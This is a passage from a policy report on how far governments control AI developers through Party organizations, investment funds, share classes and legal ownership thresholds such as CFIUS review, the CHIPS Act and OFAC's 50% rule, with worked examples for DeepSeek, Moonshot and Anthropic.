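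There is less evidence that party organizations get companies to support national policies. MacroPolo reports that 471 of the top 500 private firms took part in "national strategies", such as rural development, in 2019, up from 384 in 2015. But the share of these firms with party organizations stayed at 92% to 93% in the years MacroPolo gives figures for, so something else must explain most of the increase, unless the existing organizations became more active.

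### The line to the local Party

A party organization reports to a higher one outside the company. Under the Party's constitution, it must ask for instructions and carry out the decisions it receives, even if it disagrees with them. An executive who is also party secretary therefore has obligations to people whom the company's owners did not choose and cannot remove. A government's director on a company's board faces a similar conflict, but the role of director carries a legal duty to the company, while that of party secretary does not.

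For internet companies, the higher organization is often an Internet Sector Party Committee, led by the head of the local cyberspace administration. Ma says industries such as textiles or cars have no equivalent. By 2021, every province and nearly 80% of prefecture-level cities had one of these committees. China's internet regulator thus has a Party channel into hundreds of companies in which its investment fund owns no shares.

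Ma says party organizations use this line to pass on employees' opinions and grievances, as well as the company's own complaints about hiring, unclear policies or unfair competition. This can benefit the companies. In 2020, the Internet Sector Party Committee in Shenzhen recommended 17 entrepreneurs for China's legislative and advisory assemblies.

Nobody has published a set of these reports or the replies to them, so outsiders know much more about the reporting structure than about what is communicated through it. According to Ma, the sector committees cannot routinely organize activities inside companies. But a party secretary who manages research at an AI developer could presumably report a planned training run as easily as an employee's complaint.

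### What is known about AI developers

Among companies that build AI models, the big internet groups have the longest record of party organizations. Ma reports that Alibaba formed a party branch in 2000 and that its party organization had 3,300 members by 2018. Baidu formed a branch in 2005 and upgraded it to a committee in 2011. These dates and numbers do not show whether either party organization has any say over AI research.

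Much less is documented about specialist AI firms. iFlytek, which develops speech technology and language models, is listed in Shenzhen, so the governance code requires it to have a party organization. Its public charter would show whether the board must consult that organization. SenseTime is listed in Hong Kong through a Cayman Islands holding company. The code does not apply to the holding company, and its charter would be the wrong place to look for such a requirement, but the Company Law covers the group's mainland businesses.

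The research described here supports only an inference that SenseTime, Zhipu and DeepSeek have party organizations. Lin and Milhaupt's and Ma's data end before DeepSeek was founded. But all three companies very likely have at least three Party members, which is enough for a party organization. Members make up 6.6% of China's population, by MacroPolo's figure. If they were spread evenly, a laboratory with 150 employees would have about ten, and the chance of its having fewer than three would be about 0.2%. The real chance is probably lower, because nearly half of Party members have a college education and AI laboratories hire mostly graduates.

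Knowing that these companies have a party organization is therefore less useful than knowing who the secretary is, what other job that person has, and which outside body receives the reports.

Ma's results suggest that the Party will press hardest for party organizations in companies that provide content to the public. The 13 private internet companies with no visible party organization seldom did so and were mostly in fields such as data centres, recruitment and logistics. Small companies that did provide public content usually had a party organization. A chatbot with millions of users produces more text than most news sites, so local officials will probably care about its developer's party organization even if the company is small.

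### Answerable to the Party, with or without a committee

Some people argue that party committees make every Chinese firm answerable to the Party. The Party's rules support this view, since they require members to obey decisions by higher Party bodies wherever they work. Ma adds that companies have no legal way to hold Party bodies accountable for their requests. A company also risks looking defiant if officials approach it directly and it refuses to form a party organization.

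The opposing view is that most of these organizations are weak, and that companies want them for the access they bring. Ma finds that internet companies that earn their money in China are more likely to have party organizations than those that earn it abroad, and takes this as a sign of commercial more than ideological motives. Companies with party organizations can find it easier to get bank loans and meet officials. The president of 360 Group, a security software company, is not a Party member, but his company has had a party organization since 2011. In 2018 he joined the national advisory assembly, where he proposed that cities build digital security services of the kind 360 sells.

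The two views can be reconciled, because a company can be answerable to the Party without its committee being the reason. When Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized China's financial regulators in October 2020, he was a Party member and the company had had a party organization for twenty years. Nobody in that organization stopped the speech. Within weeks, regulators had halted the share sale of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba about 18 billion yuan. The Party exercised its authority through state agencies, which could have done the same to a company with no party organization.

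During the congresses, NetEase's party committee had employees check the company's content from inside before anyone had broken a rule. Regulators are less well placed to do this. Party committees probably add most to the state's power through this kind of routine work, but outsiders have seen very little of it at AI developers.

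## State money that reaches AI firms through investment funds

Chinese state bodies have put billions of yuan into the country's AI developers, mostly through investment funds and partnerships, so the body that supplies the money is often not the one that votes the shares.

In August 2026, WireScreen traced the owners of five independent Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. None began as a state-owned company. The state invested later, and how much influence it gained by investing varies widely among the five.

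### Guidance funds, pension money and partnerships

A government guidance fund is an investment fund that a ministry, province or city sets up to steer investment into industries it favours. The government supplies part of the capital and invites state-owned companies, banks and private investors to supply the rest. A professional manager, who may work for the state or for a private firm, picks the companies. Many guidance funds invest in other funds instead of buying shares themselves, so a city can be two or three steps away from a company it helped finance.

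Cities have often required fund managers to invest some of the money locally, so a start-up that wants it may have to open an office there. This gives the city influence over where the firm employs people and pays tax, but not over which models it trains.

The National Council for Social Security Fund, by contrast, is meant to earn a return on the reserve it manages, which will help China pay pensions as its population ages. It invests in private companies largely through funds that others manage.

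Most of these funds are limited partnerships. The managing partner (the "general partner" in legal documents) runs the fund and is liable for all its debts. The limited partners supply most of the money and can lose no more than they put in. China's Partnership Enterprise Law bars them from running the partnership or acting on its behalf.

When such a fund buys shares in an AI developer, the developer's register lists the fund as the shareholder, and the fund's managing partner decides how to vote. A city that supplied 90% of the fund's money may therefore have no say in the vote, even if the managing partner supplied only 1%.

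The partnership agreement can change this. A government that supplies much of the money may ask for a seat on the committee that approves investments, or it may own the managing partner outright. Funds seldom publish their agreements, so a city's status as a limited partner suggests, but doesn't prove, that it has no vote.

### Two ways to count an indirect stake

Look-through ownership is a holder's share of a firm once stakes held by funds and partnerships are traced back to their investors. There are two ways to compute it, and they measure different things.

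Multiplication gives the financial interest. If a holder owns a fraction *s*₁ of one company, which owns *s*₂ of the next, and so on down to the AI developer, the holder's interest is

*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ.

If several chains lead to the same developer, one adds up the results.

The control method determines how many of a developer's votes a holder controls through a chain of companies and funds. The holder controls the company or fund directly below it if it has a majority of the votes or is the managing partner. The same test applies to each further link, down to the developer's direct shareholder. The holder controls all of that shareholder's votes in the developer if every link passes the test, and none if any link fails.

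Suppose a city finance bureau owns 60% of an investment company. The investment company supplies 30% of a fund's money, and the fund owns 25% of an AI developer. The bureau's financial interest is 60% × 30% × 25%, or 4.5%. The votes depend on something that none of these percentages reveals:

| Managing partner of the fund | Bureau's financial interest | Votes the bureau controls |
|---|---|---|
| The investment company | 4.5% | 25% |
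| A private firm | 4.5% | 0% |

Multiplying the stakes along a long ownership chain also understates the top owner's control. In a chain of five 51% holdings, the owner at the top has a financial interest of only 3.5% in the company at the bottom but controls it completely.

The control method also has weaknesses. It is all or nothing, so a holder with 49% of an investment company counts for zero, even if the other 51% belongs to hundreds of people who never vote. It also requires finding out who manages each fund, which is harder than copying percentages from a register.

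### Moonshot's eighteen government bodies

WireScreen reported that eighteen government bodies hold 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company. They all hold it indirectly, through investment funds on the shareholder register, which include a growth fund with 11.8% and a technology fund with 4.0%. The 18.1% is calculated by multiplying the government bodies' shares in the funds by the funds' shares in the company.

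The national pension fund's 7.4% is about two fifths of the total. Shenzhen's finance bureau is next with 2.7%, followed by the central government's state-assets commission with 1.3%, the city of Yangzhou with 1% and Shanghai's state-assets commission with 0.8%. The other thirteen have 4.9% between them.

The total depends on which investors count as part of the state. WireScreen's 18.1% figure excludes state enterprises (4.5%), guidance funds (3.6%) and state-linked insurers (1.8%). Including them would give 28%, but might count some money twice, because guidance funds get much of their money from government bodies.

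Under the control method, the state's share of Moonshot is zero if private firms manage all the funds on the register. If a state-owned firm manages the growth fund, the share is at least 11.8%, including any private investors' money in that fund. WireScreen's report does not name either of the large funds or their managers. The pension fund's part seems more likely to be zero or close to it, given how that fund usually invests.

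These state bodies also have different aims. A pension reserve wants Moonshot's value to rise, the city of Yangzhou may want jobs, and a state-assets commission may want to show that it backs national technology. A district office with a 0.1% stake seems unlikely to be part of a plan to direct a model developer.

Even if all eighteen voted together, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, could outvote them on ordinary matters with his 51.8%. He could not amend the company's articles alone, because that takes two thirds of the votes. To block an amendment that he and his allies supported, the eighteen would need about 15 more percentage points from other investors. This assumes that the votes follow the Beijing register, but contracts with Moonshot's offshore holding company may have moved some of them elsewhere.

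### Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun

State ownership of Zhipu is easier to trace because the company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and WireScreen took its figures from the listing prospectus. Government bodies held 4.9% and Tsinghua University, where the company started, held 3.5%. Tsinghua is a public university, so one could reasonably put the state's holding at 8.4%.

The state's stake of about 8% in Zhipu is less than half of its 18.1% in Moonshot, but it might give the state more influence. No shareholder has a majority at Zhipu. Eight shareholders who have agreed to act together hold 30.2%, which gives them about 43% of the voting power by the formula for one large block among many small holders. If the state holders always voted with them, the combined block of 38.6% would have about 63%. WireScreen reports no such alliance, and a strong board would make one unnecessary. Still, an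 8% state stake is more useful to a leading group that needs allies than to a founder who can win every vote alone.

Yan Junjie held 72.1% of the votes in MiniMax when it listed. Alibaba, the largest outside shareholder, has 12.6% of the shares but only 4% or 5% of the votes if its shares carry one vote each. A state fund that bought 5% of MiniMax on the stock market would get less than 2% of the votes.

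Hong Kong's listing rules make exceptions for a few subjects, including changes to the company's constitution and the choice of independent directors, on which the extra votes don't apply. On those subjects, Yan's side has about 22.7% of the votes, in line with its shareholding, and a state fund with 5% of the shares would have about 5%.

These figures can go out of date quickly, as StepFun's did. Shanghai state investment vehicles, the state insurer China Life and Pudong Venture Capital joined its funding round in January 2026. WireScreen gives no percentage for any of them because its copy of the register dates from before April, when StepFun became a joint-stock company. That copy shows a single holding of 99%. StepFun was still preparing to list in Hong Kong at the time, and a prospectus would show how much each investor holds.

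### DeepSeek's June round

DeepSeek took its first outside money in June 2026. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan himself. Many people had expected the state's main chip fund to lead the round instead.

Most of the other investors, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, joined a partnership that took about 8.52% of DeepSeek's Hangzhou company. The national AI fund bought about 0.28% directly, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), a Chinese financial news report based on the July registration. WireScreen says the fund's is the only outside stake with voting rights, and that the commercial investors accepted a five-year ban on selling.

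The fund paid about 980 million yuan. Tencent paid about 10 billion, ten times as much, and got no vote.

One explanation for this exception is that Beijing wanted a vote at DeepSeek and Liang could not refuse. Another is that the fund's own rules kept it out of the partnership. 杨 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that another state investor missed DeepSeek's next round because it was not allowed to invest through such a structure. If the AI fund had a similar rule, it may have a vote only because it followed that rule. The available evidence fits both explanations.

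The fund is itself a limited partnership, as its registered name shows. Its managing partner therefore decides how to vote the 0.28%.

### The autumn round and the vehicle's votes

DeepSeek's next round was twice as large. It raised about 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to reports collected in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). On 17 November the company registered a new shareholder with 17.265% of the shares, Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership funded by 31 investors.

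State-backed investors supplied 27% of DeepSeek's funding round, compared with 2% in June, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). These two figures alone are not enough to show that the state was taking over DeepSeek.

For example, the state-owned telephone company China Mobile supplied 7.6522% of the vehicle's capital. The vehicle owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, so China Mobile's financial interest in DeepSeek is 7.6522% × 17.265%, or 1.32%, worth about 8.1 billion yuan at the round's valuation.

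China Mobile does not vote those shares. Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce, the vehicle's managing partner, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, a report for the business news service Yicai. Hangzhou Chengce also manages the June partnership. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, published on a Hangzhou news site, states that neither the autumn investors nor those who joined the partnership in June have votes.

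Liang has very little of his own money in the vehicle. Before the investors arrived, his company Hangzhou Chengce held 83.33% of the partnership's 6,000 yuan of capital, or 5,000 yuan. It now holds 0.0001%, about what it would hold if its 5,000 yuan were unchanged, yet it votes a block of shares worth more than 100 billion yuan. Multiplying the stakes gives Liang an interest of about 0.00002% in DeepSeek through the vehicle, while the control method gives 17.265%, roughly a million times as much.

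Here are both methods for the main holders after the autumn round:

| Investor | Financial interest | Votes controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 67.4% | About 92% |
| Tencent | About 4% | None |
| CATL and related funds | About 2.8% | None |
| China Mobile | 1.32% | None |
| CITIC Securities | 1.32% | None |
| Fund linked to China Life | 0.83% | None |
| China Telecom | 0.50% | None |
| National AI fund | About 0.39% | About 0.39% |
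| Two investors linked to the state-backed bank CICC | 0.33% | None |
| Fund linked to SMIC, a state-backed chipmaker | 0.28% | None |

IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates that Liang holds 67.4% of DeepSeek's shares, directly and indirectly. The 92% figure adds the autumn vehicle's 17.3% and the June partnership's stake, which the new shares diluted from 8.5% to about 7.0%. It assumes that Liang also votes all the shares included in the 67.4%.

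The AI fund's 0.39% stake in DeepSeek is inferred by adding the 0.23% left from its June stake after dilution to a probable second purchase of 0.16%. In November, DeepSeek issued slightly more new capital than the vehicle took. The difference is 0.16% of the company, worth almost exactly 1 billion yuan at the round's valuation. The fund reportedly invested another 1 billion yuan in the autumn and is not among the vehicle's 31 investors, so it very probably bought these shares directly, as it had in June.

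The seven state-backed entries in the table add up to about 5% of DeepSeek and about 27% of the money raised in the autumn, which suggests that the list is close to complete. The state's financial interest has grown almost eighteenfold in five months, from 0.28% in June, while its share of the votes has risen from 0.28% to about 0.39%.

Even the 5% is too high, because it treats each of these investors as wholly state-owned. For example, a state group owns only about a fifth of CITIC Securities. Counting only that share would cut the CITIC Securities entry from 1.32% to roughly 0.26%.

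Multiplying stakes along a chain of ownership can also attribute a holding to the wrong people. In August, WireScreen's records attributed 1.7% of DeepSeek to Pony Ma and 1.0% to Xu Chenye, two of Tencent's founders, and WireScreen took this to mean that they had a personal stake. But the two figures add up to almost exactly what Tencent held through the June partnership. The founders are registered owners of some of Tencent's Chinese companies, under contracts that pass the benefits to the listed group, so WireScreen may have counted Tencent's stake as theirs. The same mistake could hide a state owner or show one where none exists.

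### Why the AI fund's vote carries no weight

Liang has enough votes to pass anything that needs a simple or two-thirds majority. The AI fund's 0.39% cannot be decisive, however the other shareholders vote. The same would be true if the fund held 5% or 20%, as long as Liang stayed above two thirds.

Liang's own 67.4% stake would drop below two thirds once DeepSeek issued new shares equal to a little over 1% of the enlarged company. The votes of the two partnerships let him absorb more dilution than that. This will soon matter, since DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai, which National Business Daily confirmed with a person who knew of the plan, according to 郑. An investor that accepted non-voting units in October has in effect helped Liang keep control after the listing.

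Chinese law lets investors in a partnership expel its managing partner for causes such as serious misconduct, but by default all the other partners must agree. State-backed investors supplied about 26% of the autumn investment vehicle's capital. To expel its managing partner, they would need such a cause and the agreement of Tencent, CATL and about two dozen other investors.

Special rights like those attached to the 1% stake in ByteDance's Beijing company would give the AI fund power over DeepSeek regardless of the size of its stake, but no report on DeepSeek mentions any such rights.

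Some indirect evidence also suggests that the fund has no veto. People close to the autumn deal told 杨 that investors who asked for better conditions mostly heard that the terms were not negotiable, and that DeepSeek gave them little information about itself. DeepSeek also vetted the investors behind some of the funds and turned at least one away. A founder with that much bargaining power is unlikely to grant a veto readily. But these accounts concern the investors in the vehicle, and the AI fund negotiated a separate deal in June. Its terms could be better than theirs, and neither side has published them.

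The fund's direct stake gives it a right to information that China Mobile lacks. DeepSeek's Hangzhou business is a limited liability company, and the Company Law lets shareholders of such companies read and copy the articles, board resolutions and financial reports. China Mobile has no such right against DeepSeek because it is only a partner in one of DeepSeek's shareholders. This access may be worth more to the state than the fund's vote, which is too small to carry a decision.

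The growth in state money still deserves attention because the investors may gain influence in other ways. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud services and have many business customers, and most of the industrial investors mainly wanted to work with DeepSeek, 杨 reported. A company that depended on a state-owned telephone group for computing power would have reason to consider its wishes. But that influence would come from the supply contract, whether or not China Mobile owned 1.32%.

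DeepSeek could also have raised the money elsewhere. Demand for its shares was high enough for the company to double the size of the round and still turn investors away. The state's 27% is therefore unlikely to have bought Liang's obedience. It is more likely that state-owned companies wanted part of a successful business and accepted the same poor terms as everyone else.

### Foreign governments in American developers

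State funds also invest in foreign AI developers. Sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi back Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, according to Fortune (2026). Such funds invest a government's savings, usually abroad.

The Qatar Investment Authority increased its stake in Anthropic when the company raised $65 billion in 2026, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, was among those who gained most when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq that November, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*. MGX also invested in OpenAI in October 2024, and xAI named both MGX and the Qatari fund among its investors that December. MGX has a director on the board of TikTok's US joint venture.

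The companies announced these investors but not the percentages they hold. The size of a stake depends heavily on when the fund bought it. According to Fortune, Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion a little over a year later. A billion dollars would have bought 1.6% of the company at the first valuation and 0.1% at the second.

Anthropic's share classes are public, and they limit what any outside investor can do. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October ahead of the listing, describes these:

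| Class | Holder | Votes on general matters | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the total, from one share | None |
| T | A trust | None, but it elects most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

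A Gulf fund with Class A shares would be in much the same position as the AI fund at DeepSeek. It could vote, but the founders have a majority on everything that shareholders generally decide, and the trust chooses most of the board. If the fund holds Class N shares, it has no vote. The founders' majority comes from one share that carries no right to profit, just as Liang's control of the DeepSeek vehicle comes from a partner that put in 5,000 yuan. Because both sets of founders have separated votes from money, a rule based only on money invested would misjudge who controls either company.

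The filing describes the rights attached to each class of share, but a side agreement could give one investor additional rights, such as regular information or participation in later funding rounds. CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, can examine even a small stake in a company with sensitive technology if the stake comes with a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to non-public technical information. A foreign state fund that wants to buy quickly will therefore usually prefer to stay passive.

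A foreign government also has fewer other ways to influence a firm than the firm's home government does. Abu Dhabi can't revoke Anthropic's licences in the United States, tax it there or send regulators to its offices. It can offer more capital, cheap energy and sites for data centres, and it can withdraw those offers. Its influence depends on how badly a developer needs them. A company that has just raised $65 billion and listed its shares can probably refuse, but one that is running out of money before its next training run may not be able to.

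A treaty would have to specify which state's holdings count when foreign state funds invest in a developer, an issue that does not arise with Chinese funds in Chinese firms. A rule that added up every government's shares would combine the stakes of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, which have no known agreement to vote together. An American developer could then qualify as state-controlled even though no government, including its own, could win a shareholder vote there.

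## Ownership thresholds already used in law

US law contains at least five ownership percentages that change how the government treats a company. Congress and federal agencies set them to review foreign investment, ban apps, protect subsidies, freeze assets and control exports. Some of the rules count only shares that governments hold, while others count shares held by anyone from a given country, so a lower percentage is not always stricter.

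### 10% in foreign-investment review

CFIUS, the US foreign-investment committee, has power over deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. A holding of 10% or less of the votes is exempt only if the investor holds it "solely for the purpose of passive investment". Under the official definition, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *§ 800.243*, the investor must not intend to exercise control, must have no rights that would amount to control, and must do nothing inconsistent with being passive. An investor with the right to appoint a director loses the exemption.

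Without the condition on intent, an investor could buy 9%, campaign to replace the directors, and stay exempt. Under the actual rule, the campaign would show that the stake was not passive. But an investor's intentions are hard to prove until it acts on them.

An investor that goes above 10% loses the exemption, but this does not by itself amount to control, and CFIUS then has to judge what the stake lets the investor do. CFIUS can also review smaller stakes in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301*, a reprint of the rules, gives the example of a 4% stake whose owner may send an observer to board meetings.

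Investors who act together cannot avoid review by splitting a stake. The federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR) describes five foreign investors who each hold 10% of a company's votes. They control the company if they financed the purchase jointly and vote as a bloc, but not if they have no arrangement with one another.

### 20% for apps from foreign adversaries

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act is the 2024 law behind the sale of TikTok's US business. It bars American companies from distributing or hosting apps that a foreign adversary controls. The adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and a company counts as controlled by one of them in any of three cases:

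1. It has its headquarters or main place of business in one of those countries, or is organized under that country's laws.
2. People or companies based there own at least 20% of it, directly or indirectly, alone or in combination.
3. It is subject to the direction or control of a person or company in either of the first two groups.

The Act's 20% threshold treats a stake held by a private investor in Shanghai the same as one held by the Chinese finance ministry, so it does not measure state ownership. The Act adds such stakes together even if the investors have no connection to each other. It does not specify whether a "stake" means votes or equity, or how to calculate an indirect stake.

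The Act names ByteDance and TikTok. It covers any other adversary-controlled company only if the company's app has more than a million monthly users and the president determines that the company poses a significant threat to national security. A law enacted the same day stops data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to companies that an adversary controls. It uses the same definition of control, without those two extra conditions.

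### 25% for beneficial owners and chip subsidies

Anti-money-laundering rules commonly use a 25% ownership threshold to decide who counts as a company's beneficial owner. American banks must identify each person who owns 25% or more of a corporate customer, and one person who runs it. The European Union also uses 25%, and its new regulation, which applies from July 2027, calculates indirect holdings by multiplying the stakes along the ownership chain.

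The 25% threshold keeps the list of owners short, since no more than four people can each own a quarter of a company. But five partners with 20% each may not appear as owners at all. These rules are meant to identify individuals, so they fit state ownership badly. In China's register, for instance, state-owned companies enter their legal representative as the beneficial owner.

The CHIPS Act limits what recipients of its chip-factory subsidies may do with a "foreign entity of concern". The statute, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, includes any foreign entity "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" the government of any of four countries, but gives no percentage. Under the Commerce Department's rule, also on CustomsMobile, a foreign company qualifies if one of those governments holds at least 25% of its votes, equity or board seats.

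This rule is unusual because it counts board seats. A government with 1% of the shares and one of three directors would meet the threshold, while a government with 24% of the shares and one of five directors would not, unless it controlled the company in some other way.

The rule also covers a company if 25% of it belongs to any combination of the listed governments, companies organized in their countries, people living there, and companies in which those governments hold 25%. For example, if one of the governments owns 25% of a firm in Singapore, which owns 25% of a second firm there, the rule covers both firms, although the government indirectly owns only 6.25% of the second.

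### 49% for a foreign government behind the buyer

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, but eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires one when a buyer backed by a foreign government makes a large investment in a sensitive American business. Under eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*, the buyer must be acquiring at least 25% of the American company's votes, and a single foreign state must hold at least 49% of the buyer's votes. The parties must then file at least 30 days before they complete the deal.

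The rule adds together the holdings of one state's national, provincial and city governments, but not those of different states. For indirect holdings, it generally multiplies the percentages at each step, but it treats a parent company's stake in its subsidiary as 100%. In the official example, a government owns 75% of a company that owns 51% of the buyer. The government's interest in the buyer is therefore 75%, although multiplying the two stakes would give about 38%. If the company owned only 49% of the buyer, it would not be a parent, and the government's interest would be 36.75%.

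For a fund run by a managing partner, only the government's interest in that partner counts, however much of the fund's money the government supplied.

Crossing the 49% threshold only requires the parties to file a form, so a misclassified buyer loses some time and legal fees. Misclassifying a company under sanctions could lead to its assets being frozen.

### 50% for sanctions and exports

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes the American property of the people and companies it sanctions. It treats a company the same way if sanctioned parties together own 50% or more of it, even if the company is not on a sanctions list itself. OFAC adds up the stakes of sanctioned owners even if they are unrelated, so two sanctioned people with 25% each reach the threshold.

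OFAC counts an indirect holding in full if it runs through companies that sanctioned parties own 50% or more, and otherwise ignores it. If a sanctioned person owns 50% of one company, and that company owns 50% of another, the second company's property is frozen, although the person's financial interest in it is only 25%. If the person owns 49% of a company that owns all of another, neither company's property is frozen.

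In September 2025 the Commerce Department adopted the same percentage for its Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Until then, the restrictions did not apply to a listed company's subsidiary if it was legally distinct and not itself listed. Listed companies could set up new subsidiaries faster than officials could add them to the list.

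The affiliates rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), covered any foreign company if listed parties together owned 50% or more of it. One of its examples is a company in which one listed owner has 35% and another has 15%. If that company owns half of a second company, the restrictions also apply to the second company.

The rule was in force for six weeks before the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. The suspension was part of a trade deal with China, according to a law firm's note, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025).

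In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension of the 50% Affiliates Rule through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the decision to the continuing truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China also extended the suspension of its export controls on 16 American entities by a matching two months.

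The affiliates rule is not in force in early December 2026, but it will return in January unless the bureau acts again. The bureau has not yet considered the public comments on the rule, including any on whether 50% is too high. The suspension came from bargaining between two governments, so it is not evidence that the percentage was wrong.

### One ownership chain under three rules

Suppose the Chinese government owns 60% of a Beijing investment company, which owns 49% of an AI developer in Singapore. The United States has sanctioned the Beijing company but not the developer. The developer's other owners are Singaporean and have no ties to China, and the Beijing company has no seats on the developer's board.

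The developer is a foreign entity of concern under the CHIPS Act rule because a company organized in China owns more than 25% of it. But if the developer bought 30% of an American chip designer, its government owner's interest of 29.4% (60% × 49%) would be too small to require a CFIUS filing. The developer's assets are also not frozen, because the sanctioned company owns less than half of the developer.

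Small changes in the two stakes change the answers:

| Government's share of the Beijing company | Beijing company's share of the developer | CHIPS Act rule (25%) | CFIUS filing (49%) | Sanctions (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 49% | Inside | Outside, at 29.4% | Outside |
| 60% | 51% | Inside | Inside, at 60% | Inside |
| 45% | 51% | Inside | Outside, at 45% | Inside |

From the first row to the second, the Beijing company buys 2% of the developer, which doubles the government's interest under the CFIUS rule. If the chain in the second row began in Abu Dhabi instead and no sanctions applied, only the CFIUS rule would cover the developer, because the CHIPS Act rule applies to four countries, which do not include the United Arab Emirates.

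None of these results depends on who makes the developer's decisions. The result in the first row would be the same if a Singaporean founder owned the other 51% and won every ordinary vote, or if the Beijing company had a contract that let it choose the chief executive.

### Control and decisive influence

CFIUS defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters", whether or not the holder uses it, and the definition sets no ownership percentage. The power can come from a majority or dominant minority of votes, board seats, a contract, an informal understanding or a "special share", which would include a golden share.

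The important matters include selling the main assets, closing or moving research facilities, approving the budget, entering or ending significant contracts, and appointing senior managers. They also include hiring staff with access to sensitive technology and setting policies on confidential technical information.

In the official examples, control depends on these rights. An investor with 7% of the votes has control if it can terminate significant contracts, and so does one with 9% that can veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13%, one of seven directors and only standard minority protections does not have control, nor does one with 20% that has irrevocably agreed to stay passive. An investor that buys half the votes and agrees not to use them for ten years still acquires control, because the promise is temporary.

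The government applies a similar test to American companies that handle classified information. Under *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* in the eCFR, the test depends on a foreign party's power to direct or decide company matters and sets no ownership percentage.

European Union merger law defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a company. The European Commission uses this definition to decide which deals count as mergers under competition law, not to assess security risks. Its 2008 guidance treats vetoes over the budget, the business plan, major investments or the choice of senior managers as evidence of control, and one such veto can be enough.

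The Commission also considers how many shareholders usually attend meetings. If holders of 65% of the votes attend a typical meeting, an investor with 33% has a majority there and may control the company alone.

The two tests agree on most rights but not all:

| Right | CFIUS "control" | EU "decisive influence" |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over senior managers | Evidence of control | Evidence of control |
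| Veto over the annual budget | Evidence of control | Evidence of control |
| Veto over issuing new shares | May be evidence of control | Normally a minority protection |
| Veto over liquidating the company | Minority protection | Minority protection |
| One board seat in seven | Not enough alone | Not enough alone |

Both systems can treat several state owners as one. CFIUS considers whether the owners are agencies of the same foreign state. The European Commission considers whether a state-owned company can make decisions independently of other companies with the same state owner. In 2016 it reviewed a nuclear power venture between the French company EDF and China General Nuclear. It concluded that China's state-assets commission could coordinate the country's state-owned energy companies, and counted their revenue together.

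### A clear number or a judgment of control

Exporters and banks mostly apply the 50% rules themselves. They cannot demand an unrelated company's shareholder agreements, but they can often find out who its shareholders are. WireScreen (2025) identified more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the affiliates rule would cover, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List itself. The Sun put the number of listed Chinese entities at about 1,100 in September 2025. WireScreen sells ownership data to exporters and so benefits from a high estimate, but even a quarter of its figure would be more than 5,000 companies.

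An analyst who took one working day per company to judge who controls it would need about 90 years to cover 20,000 companies. CFIUS can make such judgments because it receives only a few hundred filings a year and can require the parties to hand over their contracts.

A numerical threshold also lets companies know in advance what the rule covers. An exporter that ships to a covered company without a licence can be liable even if it did not know who owned the company. Imposing that liability under a test as open-ended as "important matters" would be harsh.

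An ownership threshold can be hard to apply. The Commerce Department conceded that its rule would take more work than checking names against a list, especially where owners are private. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must determine the share, find a licence exception or apply for a licence.

NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) records similar worries among companies that commented on the CHIPS Act rule. Some wanted the government to replace the definition with lists they could check. Another commenter warned that China could easily create small research companies that no list would keep up with. The department kept the definition and told companies to exercise diligence.

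The exceptions that regulators attach to ownership thresholds show most clearly how a number alone can be inaccurate. The Commerce Department told exporters to treat a significant minority stake, or directors shared with a listed company, as a warning sign. It also kept the power to list a company below the 50% threshold by name and to exempt one above it. The app law's third case, "direction or control", serves the same purpose. These exceptions make the rules more accurate, but they require the judgment that the number was meant to replace.

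### Stakes just below the line

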